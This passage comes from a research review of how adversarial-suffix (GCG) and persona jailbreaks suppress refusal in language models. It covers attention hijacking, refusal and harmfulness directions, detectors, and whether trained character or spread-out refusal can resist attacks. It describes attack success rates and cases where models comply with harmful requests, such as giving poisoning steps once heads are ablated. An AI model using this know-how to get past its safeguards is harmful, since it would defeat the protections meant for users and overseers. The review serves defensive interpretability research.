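Even on that reading, the result needs a control that adds GCG suffixes to harmless requests. The classifier must match each vector to one of two averages, both computed from ordinary requests, and the vector at the end of a gibberish suffix may resemble neither. If the classifier also labeled harmless requests with GCG suffixes as harmful, it would be responding to the gibberish. The results include harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, but none with GCG suffixes.

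### Signals that remain upstream

Hu and colleagues tested which positions can cause a refusal. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. They copied vectors from the run on the harmful prompt into the run on the harmless one, three neighboring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused.

Copying the vectors at the harmful word often caused a refusal, as expected, because it effectively puts that word back into the prompt. The next token is more informative because it is the same in both prompts. In Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), copying from this token caused a refusal in more than 60% of pairs at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token of the prompt. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory. It starts at the harmful word, peaks just after it in the middle layers,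 and weakens toward the end of the prompt.

They traced this pattern in plain prompts. The claim that it persists when a suffix is added rests on the causal mask and on their detector. The detector is a small network that takes in the vectors at every token from about ten middle layers. They trained it on roughly 5,500 prompts that included no known jailbreaks, and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of a set of harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous. For comparison, they built a simpler detector that projects only the last token's vectors onto a single direction.

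| | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full detector, plain harmful prompts | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Full detector, GCG prompts | 88.3% | 85.4% |
| Last-token detector, plain harmful prompts | 50.4% | 13.3% |
| Last-token detector, GCG prompts | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GCG attacks that failed without any detector | 71.2% | 88.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that GCG suppresses the refusal signal at the last token but leaves it intact upstream. The last row casts doubt on the suppression at the last token. Most of these attacks failed, so the models presumably refused most of the prompts, yet the last-token detector flagged almost none. It must have missed signals that led to refusals. On Llama 3.1, it also missed most harmful prompts that had no suffix.

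The full detector does worse on GCG prompts than on plain ones, although the mask keeps the instruction's vectors the same. This can happen because the network has many filters and keeps each filter's strongest response across all tokens. A suffix cannot weaken a response inside the instruction, but it can produce a stronger one elsewhere, which may push the detector toward classifying the prompt as harmless.

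A detector could also flag a jailbreak prompt because its suffix is odd, even if the model doesn't register the harm. A simple filter for improbable text flagged every GCG prompt without using any information about harm. The full detector was never trained on such suffixes, so it is less likely to rely on their oddness. Testing it on harmless requests with the same suffixes would check this directly.

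### A surviving signal at the end of the prompt

Yin and colleagues read their signals at the end of the prompt, where the causal mask doesn't prevent the suffix from altering them. Their detector projects the outputs of attention heads onto the refusal direction, compares each projection with its usual value on harmless prompts, and averages the highest scores. It uses a broader set of heads than the ones attacks push toward refusal.

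They compared the detector with the model's own behavior, counting a refusal as flagging the prompt as harmful, and scored both by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged, and macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for harmless prompts. On SALAD-Bench, a set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts that includes attacks, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) scored 0.270 by its refusals, while the detector scored 0.976 using the model's activations.

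Jailbreaks cannot account for all of this gap. On a balanced set, a model that never refused would have an F1 of 0 on harmful prompts and 0.667 on harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.333. If every reply counts as either a refusal or an answer, a model can score lower only by refusing more harmless prompts than harmful ones. So the 0.270 partly reflects refusals of harmless prompts.

The adversarial part of HarmBench is a more relevant benchmark for suffixes because it includes GCG attacks. On this benchmark, the score rose from 0.737 to 0.916 on Gemma 2 but fell from 0.832 to 0.797 on Llama 2. The signal therefore survives much better in some models than in others, or at least this detector detects it much better in some than in others.

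The signal also may not represent harm. The detector uses the refusal direction, not the harmfulness direction, and some of the heads it can draw on respond to the wording of the attack, so a high score might partly mean that the prompt looks like an attack. On harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them, the detector wrongly flagged 58% when applied to Llama 3, fewer than the 67% that Llama 3 itself wrongly refused.

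### Harm that the model registers while answering

A model might miss the harm in a prompt but register it once it starts writing the answer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HARC* as groundwork for a training method that couples harmfulness to refusal. They averaged vectors over the first 32 answer tokens, then subtracted the average for harmless answers from the average for harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction for answers.

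They tested three attacks on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters): DAN, which assigns the model a persona, PAIR, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code. At the end of the prompt, DAN lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, PAIR did the reverse, and CodeAttack lowered both. During the answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and moderately for CodeAttack. The refusal signal also returned for DAN and PAIR, but too late to change the course of the answer.

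Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it, but their measurement supports a weaker claim. An answer about weapons differs from one about gardening in subject and vocabulary, and the answer direction contains all such differences. It may therefore track the answer's subject without tracking any judgment that the answer is harmful. The inverted question could help here too. Researchers could stop the model partway through an answer, ask whether the text so far could cause harm, and steer along the answer direction to see whether the reply changes.

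The study left out GCG, so it provides no direct evidence about suffixes. There is some reason to expect a similar return, because the answer tokens can attend to the instruction, whose vectors the suffix has not changed. But they can also attend to the suffix, which may keep drawing their attention away from the instruction.

### Evidence that jailbreaks lower perceived harm

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, seem to contradict much of this. (The paper is separate from the suffix-transfer study by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues.) They collected 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts, and focused on four models that are easy to jailbreak: two versions of Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 (14 billion parameters) and MPT (7 billion). They obtained a harmfulness direction by pairing each harmful request with a harmless rewrite that kept most of its words, to remove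 many differences in topic and phrasing.

Requests with a successful jailbreak had a lower cosine similarity with this direction at the end of the instruction than the same requests without one. The drop was large in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT. But the size of the drop did not predict success. A persona prompt that succeeded on 96% of requests on Qwen 1.5 lowered the similarity only slightly.

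Ball and colleagues also computed a jailbreak vector for each kind of jailbreak, which is the average change that adding the jailbreak causes in the residual stream. Subtracting this vector during a successful attack usually restored refusal. They then removed the harmfulness component from the vector and repeated the subtraction. The table gives the share of previously successful attacks, of all kinds, that still worked with the GCG vector subtracted.

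| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full GCG vector | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG vector without its harmfulness component | 46.5% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| Random vector of the same length | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% |

Removing the harmfulness component from the GCG vector eliminated most of its advantage over a random vector on the Vicuna models. On Qwen 1.5, the vector kept nearly all of that advantage, so it restored refusal there mostly through other directions.

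### How far the findings can be reconciled

Part of the disagreement is about which token position was read. Ball and colleagues say that they read the last token of the instruction, but their diagram shows prompts that end with a closing template marker, and Zhao and colleagues list an earlier version of the study among those that read the last template token. If they did read the template token, the "harmfulness" direction in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* is close to what this report calls the refusal direction, and we would expect successful jailbreaks to lower it. Ball and colleagues checked their direction by showing that it makes models refuse harmless questions, but this doesn't distinguish the two directions, because both can have that effect.

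They knew about the problem and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The drops shrank in every model except MPT but did not disappear. Position therefore explains some of the conflict, though probably not all of it.

The depth at which each study took its measurements may explain more of the difference. In Llama 3.1, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. They took their main measurements at layer 27. Ball and colleagues read the middle layer of each model, where the two directions may still overlap, so a loss of refusal could look like a loss of perceived harm. This is only a possibility, because nobody has compared the directions layer by layer in the models Ball and colleagues used.

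The type of attack also matters, and the studies largely agree on how. Attacks that rewrite the request can remove the sign of harm. Persuasion often does this in Zhao and colleagues' results, and PAIR does it in Chua and colleagues' results. GCG leaves the original request unchanged. Ball and colleagues chart the drops for twelve kinds of jailbreak, apparently from largest to smallest, and GCG comes second to last.

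The studies also differ in how they use their measurements. Suppose a request scores 0.50 for harmfulness alone and 0.35 with a suffix, and a typical harmless request scores 0. Ball and colleagues would correctly report a drop of 0.15, and Zhao and colleagues would correctly report that the prompt still counts as harmful.

Findings on persona prompts still conflict. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* found that they lowered the harmfulness signal, but *HARC* found that DAN, a persona prompt, left it intact. The two papers used different models, layers and prompts, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

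If a request produces a sign of harm at the instruction's own token positions without a GCG suffix, that sign is certain to remain there when the suffix is added. In the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, it probably also reaches the end of the suffix, though perhaps in weakened form. How much of it reaches the final template tokens is still unknown.

### A readable signal may not be one the model uses

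A detector can find information in a model's vectors that no later part of the model uses. In a successful suffix attack, for example, the instruction's vectors are exactly those that normally lead to a refusal, but the model complies anyway.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap without any attack in the prompt. After they trained models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the models began to comply with other harmful requests, but the signal of harm at the last instruction token hardly changed. This is more informative than finding the signal there during a suffix attack, because training could have changed the vectors at that token, while the causal mask prevents a suffix from changing them.

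The link from harmfulness to refusal may be weak even in untouched models. In Llama 2 and Qwen 2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction. The inverted question shows that a model can use the harmfulness signal when asked about harm, but not that it uses the signal before answering an ordinary request.

It would be useful to ask a model whether a request is harmful while a suffix is present, but the suffix could bias the answer. GCG suffixes tend to favor agreeable openings, so the model could reply "Certainly" whether or not it registers the harm. Researchers should also word the question so that "No" means the request is harmful, and check that the result holds for both wordings.

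A stronger test would combine two interventions on a successful attack. Researchers would first stop the final template tokens from attending to the suffix, which usually brings the refusal back. They would then remove the harmfulness direction from the instruction's vectors and, as a control, remove a random direction instead. If only removing the harmfulness direction made the refusal disappear again, the refusal must depend on the harmfulness signal, and the suffix had been keeping the model from acting on it. If the refusal remained, it would rest on something other than the harmfulness signal, even though researchers can read that signal in the model.

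## Is the takeover independent of the model's values?

In a successful suffix attack, signs that the request is harmful can remain at the instruction's token positions, yet the model still answers. This suggests that attention hijacking is "orthogonal" to a model's values, so even excellent values would not help, but the argument depends on claims that researchers have only partly tested. "Orthogonal" can also mean several things here.

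### The argument that no character could stop it

The case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The suffix makes the model comply by routing. It takes over the attention of the final template tokens, so little of the instruction reaches them.
2. The model fixes this routing before it consults its values.
3. Values can act only on the information that routing delivers to them.
4. So no value can stop the takeover, whatever character the model has.

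The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and all three are plausible. In any single attention head, the weights are final before the head multiplies anything by them. And a model can hardly object to a request if no information about the request has arrived. (The "value vectors" inside a head have nothing to do with values in this sense.)

### Does the suffix act by routing alone?

Most successful GCG attacks on Gemma 2 depend on the attention path from the suffix to the final template tokens. But attention along this path both determines how much those tokens draw from the suffix and passes them its content, and nobody has settled whether suffixes mainly dilute the refusal signal or oppose it.

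The best support for a pure routing account comes from vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) studies images that make such a model ignore the safety text in its system prompt. During these attacks, the researchers added 2 to the attention logits of the system prompt's tokens and left the image unchanged. This multiplies the weight of those tokens, relative to all others, by *e*² ≈ 7.4. Attack success on Qwen-VL fell from 88% to 26%. The safety text was already in the prompt, and in most cases it worked again once the model attended to it more.

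However, the boost may have raised attention to the safety text above its ordinary level. If so, the result shows that extra attention can defeat the attack, but not that the attack succeeds because the safety text loses attention. Safety text in a prompt is also an instruction from outside the model, whereas a model's values are in its weights and activations.

*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) provides evidence against pure routing. In one example from a Mistral model, 76% of one head's attention went to a safety prompt, and the model refused a harmful request. After the researchers put adversarial tokens in front of the prompt, 74% of the head's attention went to those tokens, and the model complied. But removing the head's output would have left the refusal in place. If losing the safety prompt's contribution were enough, removing the head should have worked as well as redirecting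 it. The redirected head also passes on content from the adversarial tokens, which probably matters. The comparison isn't clean, because the added tokens affect every other head too.

MLPs may also contribute. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) tested handwritten jailbreaks and found that both attention and MLP blocks carried the jailbreaks' effect. MLPs cannot route information between tokens, so if GCG suffixes work similarly, routing is only part of the mechanism.

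### Does the model fix its routing first?

The order of steps within one head does not hold for the whole network. Earlier layers help determine the queries and keys of later ones, so any information they have added to the residual stream about harm or permission can affect where a later head attends.

Suppose the query at the last template position has two entries. The first is always 2, and the second measures how strongly that position already represents harm. The instruction's key is (1, 1) and the suffix's key is (2.5, 0).

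| Query | Instruction's logit | Suffix's logit | Instruction's weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (2, 0), no harm registered | 2 | 5 | 0.05 |
| (2, 3), harm registered | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |

The same suffix takes over the attention head in the first case but gets only an equal share of its attention in the second. So routing can depend on a value representation if enough of it reaches the last position before the suffix takes over.

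It might reach that position before the suffix dominates. In Gemma 2, the suffix dominates only in the later layers, while in the two Llama models that Yin and colleagues studied, the refusal direction already emerges in the middle layers. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Some evidence also suggests that the takeover can occur without a harmful request. When Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated their comparison of suffixes on harmless instructions, GCG suffixes were again unusually dominant. This leaves open whether a stronger signal of harm would weaken the takeover, as it does in the example.

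Training complicates the premise further, because it shapes queries and keys along with everything else. A model's values may partly consist of what it attends to. If a head has learned to attend to dangerous requests and push the output toward refusal, a suffix that redirects this head has disabled part of the model's values, rather than acted before those values could affect the output.

It is closer to the truth to say that a model's values can act only on what attention delivers, because information about the request can reach the last position only through attention. But the model can also respond to missing information. For example, training could make it less likely to begin an answer when it has too little information to determine what the user wants. This disposition would require a sign that the request was unclear, but no information about the harm. It is unknown whether any model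 has such a disposition, or whether it would survive a suffix that also pushes toward agreement.

### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Orthogonal means perpendicular in geometry, but in this debate it can also mean that two things have no effect on each other, or that training one doesn't change the other.

| Meaning | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | The hijacking direction and a value direction have a cosine near zero. | Measure the cosine and compare it with the cosines of random directions. |
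| Causal | Changing the hijacking or the value representation leaves the other, and the model's behavior, unchanged. | Change each during attacks, then measure the other and the attack success rate. |
| Developmental | Training a model's values leaves its routing unchanged. | Measure how strongly the same suffixes hijack the model before and after the training. |

The geometric test is the easiest because a candidate for the hijacking direction already exists. Ben-Tov and colleagues computed it from 500 pairs of successful and failed attacks on the same instructions. For each group, they averaged the suffix's contribution to the last template position, then subtracted one average from the other. A suffix's strength along this direction correlated with its universality. Researchers could compare the hijacking direction with a value direction, extracted for instance from the model's activations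 on conduct it approves of and conduct it rejects.

A cosine near zero would be weak evidence of independence, because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The residual stream of Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) has 1,536 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√1536 ≈ 0.03 in magnitude.

Perpendicular directions can also be statistically linked. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with vectors of length one that point in random directions. If such a vector's first entry is 0.9, its second can be at most √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44, so knowing one entry provides information about the other even though the two lie along perpendicular axes.

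### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

Later layers can combine perpendicular directions. Suppose that the residual stream at the last position is (*h*, *v*), where *h* is the amount along the hijacking direction and *v* the amount along a value direction. A neuron in a later MLP computes

refusal output = max(0, *v* − *h*).

| *h* | *v* | Refusal output |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
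| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |

The two directions are exactly perpendicular, and raising *h* from 0 to 5 leaves *v* at 4. The refusal still disappears, because the neuron subtracts *h* from *v*. In the last row, a stronger value restores the refusal without reducing the hijacking. So a value might stop the attack without stopping the hijacking, and a causal test has to measure both the hijacking and the refusal.

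*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar interaction in real models. The researchers searched for a second refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one. On 128 harmful instructions, removing either direction from the residual stream lowered the stream's cosine similarity with the other direction in later layers. The removal alone would have raised that similarity by shortening the vector, so the drop most likely came from what later layers computed.

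The researchers proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the residual stream unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this standard and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), removing more of these directions made the model comply more often, and removing four or more increased compliance more than removing the usual refusal direction did.

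Representational independence is therefore possible, but researchers cannot infer it from the angle between two directions. It also describes only how those directions affect each other. Both can still affect whether the model refuses, so a value direction could be representationally independent of hijacking and still determine whether an attack succeeds.

To test causation, researchers would take successful suffix attacks and strengthen a value direction at the final template tokens in an early layer. They would then check whether the suffix's dominance score falls in later layers and whether the model refuses. Strengthening the direction is more informative than removing it, because removing a signal that the suffix has already suppressed would change little. They would also run the reverse test, blocking attention to the suffix and checking whether the value representation recovers. Both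 tests need random directions or harmless suffixes as controls.

### Can training change the routing?

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can change attention routing directly. The method runs a model on a plain prompt and on the same prompt inside a jailbreak or other misleading text, then trains the model to keep its attention patterns on the shared tokens similar. Across five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this reduced jailbreak success about as much as training the residual stream to stay the same.

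A related method froze the MLP weights and trained only the attention matrices, to keep the MLPs' internal states the same. The researchers found that these three kinds of training all worked through the same pathway in the residual stream. Routing and content therefore seem hard to train separately, which is evidence against developmental independence.

None of these methods train values, because they target stable internal states rather than good conduct. One result from Gautam and colleagues comes closer to training values. When they used the MLP-based method only against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) also became more resistant to jailbreaks. Changed routing might explain the resistance, but so might something else. A direct test would compare dominance scores for the same GCG suffixes before and after the training, with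 a copy of the model trained on neutral text as a control.

Training can also change the angles between directions. When Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to link harmfulness to refusal, the two directions moved much closer together from layer 25 onward but barely changed in earlier layers. A cosine measured in one model reflects that model's training, so it may not hold for a model with a different character.

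The test should also include new suffixes optimized against the trained model. If only the old suffixes stop working, training may have changed the routing just enough to make those particular strings fail.

### Refusal is not the whole of a model's values

Even a complete loss of the refusal signal would not show that a suffix had bypassed the model's values, because refusal is only one kind of behavior. A model may also represent honesty, concern for the people an answer could hurt, or what its developer permits, and these representations could affect an answer without using the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction, for example, is separate from refusal.

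People who think that character cannot help can reasonably reply that GCG uses gradients from the whole network, so it will tend to exploit whichever route is weakest. If better training protected the routing, the search could attack the value representations instead.

Two findings support this reply. Yin and colleagues made Llama 3 comply with 95.0% of harmful requests, and Llama 2 with 81.6%, by lowering the refusal output of eight attention heads, so a weak point can be as small as a few heads. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* used GCG to find suffixes that suppress a direction representationally independent of the usual refusal direction. These suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing that independent direction from the model's activations. An optimized suffix can therefore affect a separate mechanism when the search targets it.

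A prompt search can also target a model's character traits. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses gradients to find prompts that suppress a persona trait, such as sycophancy. When the researchers replaced the trait's direction with a random one, most of the benefit disappeared, so the search depended on the model's representation of the trait. They used the method to reduce bad traits, but it could presumably suppress good ones too.

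This reply undermines the original argument. If an attacker sometimes has to suppress a model's values, those values affect the outcome, so the takeover is not causally independent of them. The reply is a claim that no defense is perfect, which applies to protected routing and external filters as much as to character. It also assumes that the search finds the weakest route, but GCG has a limited budget and often fails. A model whose routing and values are both harder to attack could therefore be safer in practice, even if a successful suffix still exists.

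### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) make a more general argument for pessimism in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*. They treat a jailbreak as a gradual change to the input, in which the token embeddings move in small steps from a refused prompt to its jailbroken version, through points that correspond to no actual text. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to the input that moves the model toward answering without changing its assessment that the request is harmful.

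Let *g* describe how sensitive the model's tendency to answer is to small changes in the input, and let *P*(*g*) be the part of *g* along the changes that affect its reading of harm. The refusal-escape direction is

*R* = *g* − *P*(*g*).

Suppose the input has only two dimensions, and only the first affects how harmful the request seems to the model. If *g* = (3, 4), then *P*(*g*) = (3, 0) and *R* = (0, 4). An attacker can push the model toward answering by moving the input along the second dimension. If *g* were (5, 0), the model's tendency to answer would depend only on how harmful the request seemed, and *R* would be zero. So refusal-escape directions are perpendicular to perceived harm by definition, but moving along them changes whether the model refuses.

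Chen and colleagues trace *R* through the network and split it exactly into contributions from five sources:

- **Normalization**, the steps that rescale each vector before a layer uses it.
- **Attention.**
- **The MLPs.**
- **The residual connections**, which add each layer's output to the residual stream.
- **The terminal source**, the part of the final answer-or-refuse signal that the model's reading of harm does not account for.

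In this analysis, attention is a source of escape directions. Attention and the MLPs are also the two components that would have to cancel the contributions from normalization, the residual connections and the terminal source, which vanish only under exact geometric conditions. A small change to the input can alter both the attention weights and the content, but the analysis treats each attention layer as a single operation, so the attention term combines the two effects. Even a large attention term would therefore not be evidence of hijacking.

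#### The trade-off between safety and usefulness

The paper also proves that a model may be unable to eliminate all escape directions and remain fully useful. The proof relies on a property of real-analytic functions, which are very smooth. If two of them agree on any small open region, they agree everywhere on the connected region where both are defined. So if attention and the MLPs do exactly what is needed to eliminate escape directions around harmful inputs, their behavior around harmless inputs is fixed as well. If useful answers require different behavior there, no setting of the weights can achieve both.

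This requires several assumptions:

- The harmful and harmless inputs lie in one connected region where the relevant functions are real-analytic.
- The model must eliminate escape directions exactly, at every input in the harmful region.
- The behavior needed for harmless inputs differs from what the elimination requires.

Chen and colleagues consider the last assumption likely but do not prove it for every model. They also note that reducing escape directions below some threshold may be enough in practice. A simple function shows how much this matters. No real-analytic function can equal exactly 0 for every *x* between 0 and 1 and exactly 1 for every *x* between 2 and 3. But

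*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−20(*x* − 1.5)))

stays below 0.00005 in the first range and above 0.9999 in the second. The theorem rules out perfection under its assumptions, but it sets no minimum success rate for attacks and does not show that better values would fail to help.

#### What the experiments add

Chen and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters against five kinds of attack, including GCG. They used 100 pairs of refused and jailbroken prompts for each combination of model and attack. The terminal source pushed most consistently toward answering, while the contributions of attention and the other sources varied more. Taken at face value, this suggests that attention is not the main weakness.

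The result depends on how the model's reading of harm is represented. The analysis uses a single direction for each prompt, the one along which small changes to the plain harmful request most affect refusal. One direction is unlikely to capture everything the model takes harm to be, and whatever it misses at the final layer is counted toward the terminal source.

Chen and colleagues report that escape directions account for nearly all of the local shift toward answering, but for GCG suffixes their method guarantees this result. To compare the two prompts, they padded the plain request with blank positions where the suffix would go and set the harm direction to zero at those positions. A suffix changes only those positions and leaves the request's own tokens alone, so any effect it has on refusal counts as an escape by construction. The result is informative only for attacks that rewrite the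 request.

Chen and colleagues call these choices one reference version of the theory and recommend comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones. GCG fits the gradual picture less well than the other attacks. The point along the path at which the model first complied varied more for GCG, possibly because a gibberish suffix works only when it is nearly complete.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the angle between attention hijacking and a value representation, or tested for a causal link between them. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how the directions that hijacking amplifies relate to those found in earlier studies. Ball and colleagues combined all shifts perpendicular to the refusal direction into a single length, which can't distinguish a shift along a value direction from any other perpendicular change.

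*From Stories to Features* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. The researchers used a large set of concept vectors, each a direction that stands for one concept, to find which concepts changed most in the model's state at the last template token when a GCG suffix was added. Across models, the suffixes shifted the state toward concepts such as generating harmful content, gaming a preference model (a model that scores answers during training) and disclosing secrets, before the model wrote anything.

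The shift in the model's state toward concepts of bad conduct suggests that suffixes change representations related to values, as well as weakening refusal. Merely blocking information about the request would not obviously cause that shift. But the concept labels may be misleading. In Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters), one of the three largest shifts was toward fulfilling requests written in a cipher, which could just mean that the suffix looks like encoded text. Random gibberish of the same length would be a useful control.

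The comparison also does not show whether the hijacked attention produced the shifts. To find out, researchers could measure how much of the suffix's contribution to the last template token in each layer lies along these concept vectors. They could then remove only that part, leaving the attention weights unchanged. If the model refused again, and removing an equally large part along random directions did not restore refusal, the attack would depend on changing the model's value representations, and the takeover would be one way it does so.

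## Where a stable character could still intervene

A model's character is the stable pattern of values and conduct that training gives its assistant persona. If the takeover depends at least partly on the model's values, character could interfere with an adversarial suffix at several points. Training could change which tokens the final template tokens attend to. While the model reads the prompt, its character could influence the answer by several routes, and a suffix would have to block them all. While writing the answer, the model could detect what it is writing and stop.

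There is some evidence on each possibility, but most of it comes from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Character training teaches a model how to conduct itself in general, and refusing harmful requests may be only a small part of that. Safety training's success at some stage therefore shows that training can make a difference there, but not that a good character would.

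### What character training changes

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents what it describes as the first open method for training a model's character. The method starts from a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that describe a persona. A stronger model with the constitution in its prompt answers a set of questions, and the model in training learns to prefer those answers to its own. It then writes 12,000 texts, a mix of self-descriptions and conversations with itself, and trains on them.

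Researchers trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to have each of 11 personas. The "flourishing" persona puts the good of humanity above everything else, and the "mathematical" persona is fond of logic and mathematical analogies.

Two tests measured how firmly the personas held. One added an instruction to drop any role-play and answer as the model's real self, then checked whether a classifier could still recognize the persona. Trained characters generally held up better than personas created by a system prompt or steering. In the other test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. The classifier's F1 scores on the second answer were 0.86 to 0.95, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without the self-written texts.

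The second test resembles recovery from a bad opening, because the trained model has to return to its character after text that doesn't fit. But that text has the wrong tone rather than harmful content. Both tests measured whether the persona persisted, not whether the model complied with harmful requests, and neither used optimized suffixes.

A persona in a system prompt affects the answer only if later positions attend to that prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which such personas faded over a conversation as attention to the system prompt decreased. A suffix could cause the same loss all at once. A trained character, by contrast, is in the weights, which the model applies at every position, so a suffix cannot draw attention away from it. The suffix can still deprive the character of information about the request.

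It is unknown whether character training also changes routing. Gautam and colleagues showed that training can change routing when it targets attention patterns directly, but nobody appears to have compared dominance scores before and after character training.

### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can also look for a character in the model's activations. A persona vector is a direction that represents one trait, such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a difference between two averages, as the refusal direction is. Researchers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or measure the activations along it to see how strongly the trait is present.

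Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the assistant persona as a whole. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and recorded the average activations during the answers. This direction, the Assistant Axis, is the average activation during the model's ordinary behavior minus the average across the roles it fully adopted.

Jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, while the same questions without a persona produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Steering the models toward the Assistant end of the axis made them much less likely to give harmful answers.

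A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes the residual stream only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. With *v* for the axis, scaled to length one, and *τ* for the lowest value allowed along it,

*x*′ = *x* − *v* · min(*x* · *v* − *τ*, 0).

If *τ* is 5 and the residual stream measures 2 along the axis, the formula adds 3 to bring it up to 5. If the stream already measures 7, nothing changes. On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

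These jailbreaks were readable persona prompts, and the result may not carry over to GCG suffixes, which are gibberish and assign no persona. A model that starts to answer a harmful request could still be close to the Assistant end of the axis, because helpfulness is a large part of the Assistant's character, and capping would then do nothing.

The axis is also only a moderate guide to harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

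Capping may also start too late to prevent the hijacking. It worked best about 70 to 90% of the way through the network, whereas in Gemma 2 the suffix starts to dominate at about 60%. If larger models are similar, capping would have to work mainly by correcting what the suffix had already written into the residual stream.

Researchers could settle part of this question by adding GCG suffixes to harmful requests and checking whether successful attacks move the model farther along the Assistant Axis than failed ones do.

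### Several routes to a safe answer

A suffix can suppress refusal more easily if refusal depends on a few attention heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction and switched off the top ones. In one example, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) refused to explain how to poison someone's food, but began a step-by-step guide once 50 of its 1,024 heads were off.

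They then trained four models to spread refusal over more heads. During training on 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals, they switched off each head at random half of the time, so the model had to learn to refuse without relying on any particular head. All heads stayed on for harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful answers under an attack that uses GCG-style suffixes.

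| Model | Original | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen (7 billion) | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen 2 (7 billion) | 75% | 8% |

The models refused harmless but dangerous-sounding requests about as often as before, so they had not learned to refuse everything. Switching off the most important heads did much less damage than before, which suggests that refusal had spread across more heads.

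These effects are large, but they are measured against the original models. A fairer baseline would be a copy of each model trained on the same 256 refusals with all its attention heads on, because some of the gain may come from the extra refusal training. The result also means much more if the suffixes were optimized against the trained models, because suffixes optimized against the originals might fail after almost any retraining.

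Spreading refusal over many attention heads helps only against certain attacks. Suppose a model has 40 units of refusal signal, either in 4 heads that write 10 units each or in 40 heads that write 1 unit each.

| Attack | Signal left with 4 heads | Signal left with 40 heads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Silences the 4 strongest heads | 0 | 36 |
| Cuts every head's output by 95% | 2 | 2 |

The second attack is closer to what a strong hijacking suffix might do. All the heads at one position in a layer compute their queries from the same residual stream, so a suffix that suits those queries could take over many heads at once. Having more heads at the same position would then offer little protection. Routes through different positions or layers should help more. For example, some heads could collect information about harm before the suffix dominates, or answer tokens could attend to the instruction again.

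Switching attention heads off during training also imitates only part of an attack. It reproduces the loss of a head's contribution, as in dilution, but a hijacked head may produce output that works against refusal.

A stable character might also give a model ways to avoid harmful answers without refusing. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the Assistant, the models mostly still engaged with the question but redirected it. Llama 3.3, in the role of an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts where it had previously suggested sabotage. If redirection and refusal rely on different activation directions, a suffix that suppresses only refusal would leave redirection available. Nobody seems to have checked this. Redirection would also complicate scoring, because a crude grader that looks for refusal phrases would count a redirected answer as a successful attack.

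### Stopping partway through an answer

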